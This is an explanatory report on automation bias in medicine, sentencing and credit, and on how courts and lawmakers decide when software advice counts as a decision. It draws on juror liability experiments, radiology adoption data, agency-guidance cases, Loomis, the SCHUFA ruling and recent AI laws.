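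Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries choose between the experts each side hires.

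| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 survey, rejecting the AI's advice lowered the doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68 points. Respondents therefore rated a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice as more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose.

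Whenever the doctor accepted the advice, the harm to the patient suggested that the advice was wrong. Participants still rated these doctors as more reasonable than those who had rejected advice that was apparently right.

By 2023 the American penalty for going against the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made no meaningful difference. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the two surveys also worded the question slightly differently.

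German doctors judged the nonstandard dose to be as reasonable as the standard one when the AI had recommended it, and 0.76 points less reasonable when the AI had not. The AI's support thus helped protect the doctor from criticism for choosing an unusual treatment. The size of this effect is uncertain because the sample included only 248 German doctors.

These ratings cover only cases that ended badly. A doctor who correctly rejects dangerous advice may prevent the harm, and then there is nothing to sue over. Tobia and colleagues therefore point out that a doctor who is confident enough that the advice is wrong should still reject it.

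### Missed findings and the AI's error rate

Bernstein and colleagues studied a different mistake, a radiologist's failure to notice a brain bleed or lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants blamed the radiologist more if AI had detected the abnormality. According to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist in that situation. Bernstein warned that missing an abnormality AI has found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

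Participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had made the same mistake, according to Penn State. One reason may be that people overestimate AI. Bernstein told the health care news outlet AJMC (2026) that patients may have "unrealistically high expectations" of it.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the penalty for disagreeing with it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. 2 Minute Medicine reports that the researchers disclosed the AI's false discovery rate (the share of its flags that are false alarms) and its false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that miss an abnormality).

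Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans and 50 of those patients have nothing wrong. Jurors who are told this can see why a radiologist might dismiss a flag. Otherwise, they may assume that flags are nearly always right. If only 5 of the 100 flags were false alarms, telling jurors would presumably protect the radiologist less, and it might even increase the blame. Hospitals therefore can't count on disclosing error rates to protect doctors who disagree with a very accurate tool.

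Blame also depends on how the radiologist uses the software. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who made the same wrong diagnosis after reading a scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who read it once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign of care, even though it did not help the patient.

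Together, the juror experiments support the deviation-cost model's assumption that people are penalized more for mistakes they make when going against advice. They don't show that doctors change their decisions as a result. Jurors in a real trial would also hear from experts on both sides, who might disagree about whether the software deserved any trust.

### Changes to what the user sees

If recommending an action creates the pressure, a tool could show only a prediction. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw probabilities and gave them too little weight, while many participants in the trials with suggested diagnoses accepted wrong ones. The format may not explain this difference, because *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found that people underweighted the advice. To isolate the effect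 of the format, researchers would need to give similar people the same information about the same cases and show only some of those people a recommended action. Kentucky's change to its bail rules came closer to that comparison than these trials did.

Another option is to make users commit to an answer before they see the advice, as Bennett proposed for judges. The dermatology doctors did this and still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. Everyone in that study answered first, however, so they might have done worse without this step. In a trial that *AI Consilium* summarizes, Everett and colleagues (2026) compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, so doctors don't seem to need to decide first to benefit from advice. Deciding first may still help them in court, because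 a jury may think a doctor who looks again after seeing the advice was more careful.

Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with pictures explaining the AI's reasoning. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Explanations should therefore be most useful when they make checking quicker. Citations can do this, but the dermatology doctors were much more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a citation backed CORA's wrong one.

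Many organizations ask people to write down reasons only when they disagree with the software, which makes agreeing easier. In the earlier bail example, a page of paperwork for each deviation lowered the judge's cutoff from 25% to 20%. Requiring the same page for every decision would restore the 25% cutoff, because the judge would have the same paperwork whether agreeing or disagreeing. This would not reduce blame, though, and busy people might paste in the same sentence every time.

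The trial in Pakistan suggests that requiring written reasons may not be enough. Whether or not they agreed with ChatGPT, the doctors were scored partly on the evidence they gave for and against possible diagnoses, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because all the doctors had to give this evidence, the trial doesn't show whether giving it prevented some mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible ways to reduce automation bias, but requiring a written reason doesn't guarantee such thinking.

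A tool can also withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain, as McLaughlin and Spiess propose. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present. Users may take the lack of advice to mean that the tool found nothing. If so, a message such as "uncertain, please review" might work better than showing nothing, although it would interrupt people more often.

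Training has not been a reliable substitute for these changes. Errors still got through after the 20-hour course in Pakistan. In the hiring experiment, some participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations between race and status. They were up to 13 percentage points more likely to favor candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job, but individual comparisons between the groups were not statistically significant.

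### From a short trial to routine use

The participants in these trials had no reason to fear a lawsuit, usually received no feedback on whether the advice was right, and did not have months to learn where a tool was weak. In everyday use, feedback could teach people to catch a tool's mistakes, but a long run of correct answers could also make them stop checking.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses data on 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans from a large hospital system, collected as the system introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The software labels each scan as showing a clot or not, and moves scans with a suspected clot to the top of the radiologist's queue with an orange alert.

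Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then leveled off. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or become more deferential. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the findings were false alarms, but the diagnoses in the data come from the radiologists' own reports. Follow-up scans don't help much, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days and treatment may have dissolved some clots by then.

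Over the same period, the average radiologist's workload rose from 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, while the time from order to diagnosis held steady at 3.6 hours and patient deaths were roughly unchanged. Busier radiologists may have had less time to dispute a finding, but they were also becoming more familiar with the software, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Even after years of using the software, some radiologists still rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Those who hovered their cursor over about 26% of the alerts agreed with 91% of the positive findings. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered over 8% of alerts and among those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group mostly bypassed the software and the 45% group examined its findings closely. An audit of agreement rates alone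 would not have distinguished these two groups.

The pathology experiment tested time pressure under more controlled conditions. Experts gave up a correct judgment for a wrong AI estimate about 7% of the time with or without time limits, but under time pressure their estimates in those cases were further from the truth. This is weak evidence, since there were only 38 such cases in total, but it suggests that a hospital could have the same number of harmful reversals on a busy day as on a quiet one, with larger errors on the busy day.

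The effect of an audit is even less clear. The trials with doctors involved no threat of blame, and the juror experiments measured blame without observing any doctor's decision. Researchers could test the effect by giving doctors the same cases and advice, but telling only some of them that a reviewer will later see what the AI recommended. If those doctors agreed with the AI more often than the others, including in cases where they had first confidently given a different answer, fear of blame would be the likely reason.

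## How the law tells advice from decision

An organization that calls its software's output advice may escape rules written for automated decisions. Courts and lawmakers therefore need a way to recognize decisions labeled as advice. They can look at the label, at whether a person has the formal power to reject the advice, or at how much the advice changes what people do. American judges have argued about this for decades in disputes over government agencies that issue "guidance" instead of rules.

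### An action level for corn

A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its choices before the rule can bind anyone. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts "general statements of policy", in which an agency only tells the public how it plans to use its discretion. An agency can therefore save a lot of work by calling a rule a policy statement.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a poison that mold produces in corn, without first inviting public comments. Above that level, the agency might go to court to stop a shipment. Consumer groups sued because they thought the FDA was letting too much contaminated corn through. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled that the action level was a binding rule and that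 the FDA should have invited comments before setting it.

The Congressional Research Service's *General Policy Statements* (2016) explains that the court's test was whether a policy "genuinely leaves the agency and its decisionmakers free to exercise discretion". According to Quimbee's case summary, *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*, the FDA had conceded that it could not prosecute producers who met the level. A producer with corn at 19 parts per billion therefore could not be prosecuted, regardless of an inspector's judgment of the corn.

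The action level did not bind producers in the same way. To stop a shipment at 25 parts per billion, the FDA still had to prove that the corn was adulterated, and could not rely only on its exceeding the action level of 20. The majority did not think this settled whether the action level was a binding rule. Judge Kenneth Starr, who dissented on this point, thought a policy was not a binding rule if it had no legal force in a later court case.

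### Marching orders from headquarters

In 2000 the same court applied this reasoning to advice from one level of government to another. States issue air pollution permits to factories and power plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block a permit by objecting within 45 days. A 1992 EPA rule required states to add regular monitoring to a permit if the underlying pollution standard had none. In 1998 the EPA told states in 19 pages of guidance to check whether existing monitoring was good enough, and to require more if it wasn't.

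More monitoring can be expensive. A single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 a test, a company that had to test monthly instead of yearly would pay $240,000 a year, up from $20,000.

In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the EPA pointed to the last paragraph of its document, which described the contents as "intended solely as guidance". The D.C. Circuit dismissed this as boilerplate that the EPA had been adding to its guidance since 1991. The court ruled that a document is binding "for all practical purposes" if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies or states to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. State officials were already using the guidance to demand extra equipment, so the EPA had changed its rule without following the required procedure.

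Judges sometimes also count how often an agency departs from its own advice. In a 1994 case, the Federal Communications Commission had used a schedule of fines about 300 times and claimed only eight departures, according to the Congressional Research Service. Besides this agreement rate of about 97%, the court could consider the reasons for the eight exceptions. It doubted that most of them were real exercises of discretion, and it set the schedule aside.

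### The retreat toward wording

After losing the aflatoxin case, the FDA kept its action levels but declared in 1990 that they were guidelines for deciding when to prosecute, and they remained influential, according to Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*. In later instructions on animal feed, the FDA wrote that action levels don't bind courts, industry or the agency itself, and that it might act against food below a level or leave food above it alone. This gave inspectors more freedom on paper, but a farmer deciding whether to ship corn at 25 parts per billion would still want to know the action level.

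The appeals court has since given more weight to formal legal effect, and in a 2014 case about mining permits it called this the most important factor. It accepted that companies might feel pressure to follow guidance because "the writing is on the wall", but nobody had ordered them to do anything. In 2020 the court considered numerical thresholds that the EPA had suggested for judging whether a new pollution source matters, and it called the question of when such guidance is final enough to challenge "seemingly labyrinthine" (D.C. Circuit, 2020).

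Judges can read a document in an afternoon, but finding out how hundreds of officials use it would take a long inquiry. As a result, judges decide the cases mainly by whether a document uses words like "shall" or "may", according to the law professor Parrillo in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*. He found only one appeals ruling that clearly relied on officials' rigid behavior alone. Agencies have learned from this pattern, and lawyers at the EPA now check guidance for words that sound mandatory.

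### Why companies follow guidance they may ignore

Parrillo interviewed 135 people in 2016 and 2017 to find out what happens outside court. About half worked in industry, a quarter in agencies, and most of the rest for nonprofits and unions. They described eight areas of regulation, including drugs, banking, aviation and the environment. Companies often faced overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but some felt very little. Parrillo traces the difference to four features of how the government regulates them.

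The pressure is strongest when a company needs approval in advance. A drug maker waiting for a license may have a good argument for doing something differently, but making it could delay a valuable product. Companies that agencies inspect constantly also feel pressure to comply, because they will inevitably break some minor rule and want officials to trust them when it happens. Many companies employ compliance officers, whose careers depend partly on staying on good terms with the regulator. A company may also fear an investigation that would be expensive even if it won.

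Companies were less likely to follow the guidance where these features were weak. Parrillo's examples include workplace safety rules for smaller employers and consumer protection by the Federal Trade Commission. Legal status can't explain the difference, because the documents in these areas have much the same status as the ones that drug makers follow closely.

An agency can relieve the pressure by granting exceptions, but officials have their own reasons to refuse. A company's competitors complain if it gets special treatment, and journalists or members of Congress may suspect favoritism. Granting one exception also encourages more requests, each of which takes time to study and often needs a senior official's signature. Like the judges and loan officers, these officials face both a deviation cost and a review cost. Both can arise even if nobody intended the guidance to bind.

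In an influential 1992 article, Robert Anthony accused agencies of deliberately coercing companies through guidance. Parrillo thinks bad faith is usually the wrong explanation. This matters for the legal test, because a court that looks for intent to coerce will miss pressure that comes from the permit system itself. Parrillo recommends that agencies explain each exception in writing and then offer it to everyone in the same position. That would answer the charge of favoritism but take more staff time.

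Interviews can't show how often companies give in. Parrillo found interviewees through referrals, and 58 of the 100 who worked outside the agencies had once worked for one. These people know the system well, but they may remember disputes better than the many times a company followed guidance because it seemed sensible.

### Eric Loomis and the score that may not decide

A risk score at sentencing raises the same problem in a single courtroom. Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

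Before sentencing, the judge received a report with results from COMPAS, commercial software that compares a defendant with groups of earlier offenders and rates risk from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentence was six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

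Eric Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited the score's use. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but they may consider it when deciding whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it is not "the determinative factor".

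Those two questions are hard to keep apart, since a judge who decides that a defendant can't safely live in the community will usually choose prison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, made a similar point in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, saying that, all else being equal, a high score will make someone much less likely to avoid prison.

The ruling also requires judges to explain what else supports the sentence, but the explanation may not reveal whether the score made the difference. Suppose a judge assigns points to each reason for prison and rules out probation if the total reaches 10. The crime is worth 5, the defendant's record 4 and a high risk score 2, for a total of 11. The judge can truthfully list the crime and the record as independent reasons, but without the score the total would have been 9 and the defendant would have received probation.

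Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that the sentence would have been acceptable if nobody had mentioned the score. But people don't reliably know what influenced them, as the German dice experiment showed.

Every report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings to the judge that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that some studies found it rated minority offenders as riskier, that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. Few institutions state in advance how much disagreement they expect, but the state corrections department estimated that its staff would disagree with the software in about 10% of cases, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin quoted that estimate.

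The test applied to Loomis was easier for the state to meet than the one in *Peugh*, where the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether a higher guideline range created a significant risk of a longer sentence. The two rulings don't conflict, because *Peugh* concerned a different constitutional right. Still, Loomis would have had a better chance if he had only needed to show that a high score made prison more likely.

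### A credit score that counts as a decision

Europe's top court reached a very different result for credit scores. SCHUFA, a private German company, collects data on consumers and sells lenders a score for how likely each person is to repay. A lender turned down a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had scored her. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

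Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a national law authorizes. Even then, people have safeguards, which can include human review and the right to contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

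These rights would have had little value if the lender alone had made a decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) repeats the German court in Wiesbaden's account of the problem. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have had to explain it, because it would have made no decision. The lender might have had to explain the score but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap by treating the production of the score as the decision. A computer had calculated the score without human involvement, so it met the "solely automated" requirement. Whether it counted as a decision depended on what lenders did with it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They held that producing a score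 is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, according to the National Law Review.

A loan officer's formal power to approve a loan therefore didn't matter if the officer almost never approved applicants with poor scores. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 fall on the company that calculates the score as well as the lender.

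Under the ruling, whether a company that sells scores has made an automated decision can depend on how its customers use them. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, while another reviews each file and lends to 40 of every 100. SCHUFA sends both banks the same number, calculated in the same way. It has probably made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but not about the second's, and it may not know how each bank uses the score.

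"Almost all cases" also describes only how often decisions agree with the score, which doesn't show how much the score influenced them. This may not matter much for Article 22, because an applicant needs an explanation of the score even if another method would have led to the same refusal.

### What followed in Germany

According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the EU Court of Justice left national courts to determine case by case whether a score decides a loan, rather than presuming that scores generally do. That puts rejected applicants in a difficult position, since the bank holds the evidence of how it uses scores.

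In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth, Bavaria, held that if a business pays for a score, courts may presume that the score decisively influenced the business unless there is evidence to the contrary. This shifts the burden of proof. Paying for a score is weak evidence that a business follows it, because people also pay for information they give little weight. The presumption makes more sense as a way to get evidence from the companies that have it.

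Another German court told the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, whose office had rejected OQ's original complaint, to make SCHUFA explain its scores properly. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the judges saw little reason for secrecy because SCHUFA had already promised full transparency for future scores. Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* reports that the company introduced a new scoring method on March 17, 2026. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people.

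These changes help people understand and dispute a score. They don't give a loan officer more time or more reason to lend to someone with a poor score. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) lists human review among the rights of people for whom a score is decisive, but the reviewer will probably see the same score.

The reasoning also applies well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a parallel with AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make.

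### How newer laws define assistive software

Newer laws draw the line between assistance and decision in different places. Lawmakers have since postponed or reopened some of these laws, so the original definitions are a better guide to the possible approaches than to what a company must do today.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural one or preparation for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The company that makes the software assesses whether it qualifies before selling it, so the exemption relies on a forecast of the software's influence on decisions.

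Article 14 requires the makers of systems that remain high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a recommendation. It does not require anyone to show that people use this power to override. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

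The California privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Human involvement takes software outside this definition only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for important decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the part that governs it. An earlier draft would also have covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision. The state civil rights regulator's employment rules, in force since October 2025, do cover systems that facilitate a human decision. The employment rules can therefore cover an employer's software for ranking applicants even when the privacy rules do not.

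Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered software that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The law could therefore cover software that only assisted with a decision. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with a new test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect for automated decisions in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

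Under a 2016 US law, software that supports a clinician can avoid regulation as a medical device only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the clinician to rely primarily on them. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its 2022 guidance on this exemption. The agency now does not plan to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The guidance is officially nonbinding, but a company that ignores it risks having the FDA treat its product as an unauthorized device, the kind of pressure Parrillo's interviewees described.

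### One tool in two hospitals

Software might read a stroke patient's record and recommend either intensive or standard rehabilitation. The software displays the reasons for each recommendation, and a doctor can reject it with one click. The maker sells the software as decision support.

In Hospital A, doctors spend a minute on each case, rarely open the record and accept 97 recommendations in 100. In Hospital B, doctors read the whole record before they look at the recommendation, and they accept 80 in 100. The table shows how each law's definition would apply, setting aside which organizations and kinds of data the law covers.

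| Law | What it mainly looks at | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Expected influence, judged from the software's function | No exemption, because the software profiles patients | Same |
| GDPR, Article 22, after the SCHUFA ruling | Actual influence | Probably an automated decision | Probably not |
| UK test of 2025 | What the human does | Probably solely automated | Not solely automated |
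| California privacy rules | Formal power, plus what the human does | Covered, if doctors don't analyze the output and other information | Not covered |
| Colorado law, as passed in 2024 | Capacity to influence | Covered | Covered |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Intended use, and whether the doctor can see the reasons | May be exempt | Same |

Under the EU AI Act, the Colorado law and the FDA exemption, the software has the same status in both hospitals, because these rules depend on what it is for and what it can do. Its maker can therefore work out how they apply before the first sale. The other three depend on how doctors behave, so the same product can count as assistive in one hospital and as a decision-maker in another.

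None of the six depends on the maker's label alone. The FDA exemption comes closest, since a company's description is important evidence of its intent. Nor does any of them set an override rate that would settle the question. That is probably wise, because Hospital A could reach Hospital B's 80% by telling its doctors to reject every fifth recommendation, without making its patients any better off.

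### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Several of these laws assume that a person with enough authority and information will catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required.

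Green thinks such policies can be worse than useless, because they make a tool easier to adopt without making it safer. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a flawed tool can point to the human who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a system they did not choose and could not properly check.

He would first require the agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence before the agency could use the tool. Under this approach, Hospital A would need to test whether its doctors notice bad recommendations in the minute they have, because a reject button alone would not be enough.

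The evidence for Green's pessimism about human oversight is strong but not uniform. Planted errors misled even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, but the Dane County judges did better than their risk tool alone, and cardiologists usually caught a language model's fabrications. Because oversight sometimes works, there is more reason to test it in each setting than to assume that it fails.

Testing also costs money, so a small town that wants software to schedule building inspections may not be able to afford a trial. It might keep a worse manual system because nobody has to prove that the manual system works.

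### The case for a bright line

A rule that depends on actual influence is hard to follow, because nobody can measure the influence of a tool that isn't yet in use. Once it is in use, measuring its influence requires finding out what people would have decided without it. A company selling the tool to 200 customers would need to study each one, and its legal position could change when a customer hired faster or more careful staff.

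Clear labels avoid most of these problems. If the law lists the covered uses and the features that take software out of the category, a buyer, a regulator and a patient can all check in advance whether a product is covered. That predictability is also the best argument for the formal test in cases about agency guidance. The Congressional Research Service warns that if policy statements required heavier procedures, agencies might publish fewer of them and leave the public unsure of their plans. Parrillo adds that if knowing about the pressure on companies disqualified an agency from giving advice, many agencies could hardly give any.

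A broad test of influence could also cover too much. A spreadsheet that sorts job applicants by years of experience can affect who gets an interview. If the law imposed the same duties on every such tool as on a system that scores people's personalities, employers would spend much of their compliance effort on harmless software, and regulators would have less time for riskier systems.

People can get around a bright line by redesigning their products or documents to fall on the right side of it. The EPA added disclaimers, and the FDA turned its action levels into prosecution guidelines. A software company can add a reject button in an afternoon. Lines based on what a tool is used for, such as hiring or credit, are harder to evade than lines based on a human's formal role, because an employer can't easily pretend that a hiring tool is for something else.

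Lawmakers can also use the two kinds of test at different times. Before a sale, a list of uses can determine who must keep records of recommendations and decisions. If someone later complains, regulators or courts can use those records to examine how much the recommendations actually influenced the decisions. The Bayreuth court's presumption is similar, because payment for the score, which anyone can check, obliges the company to produce evidence about the harder question of the score's influence.
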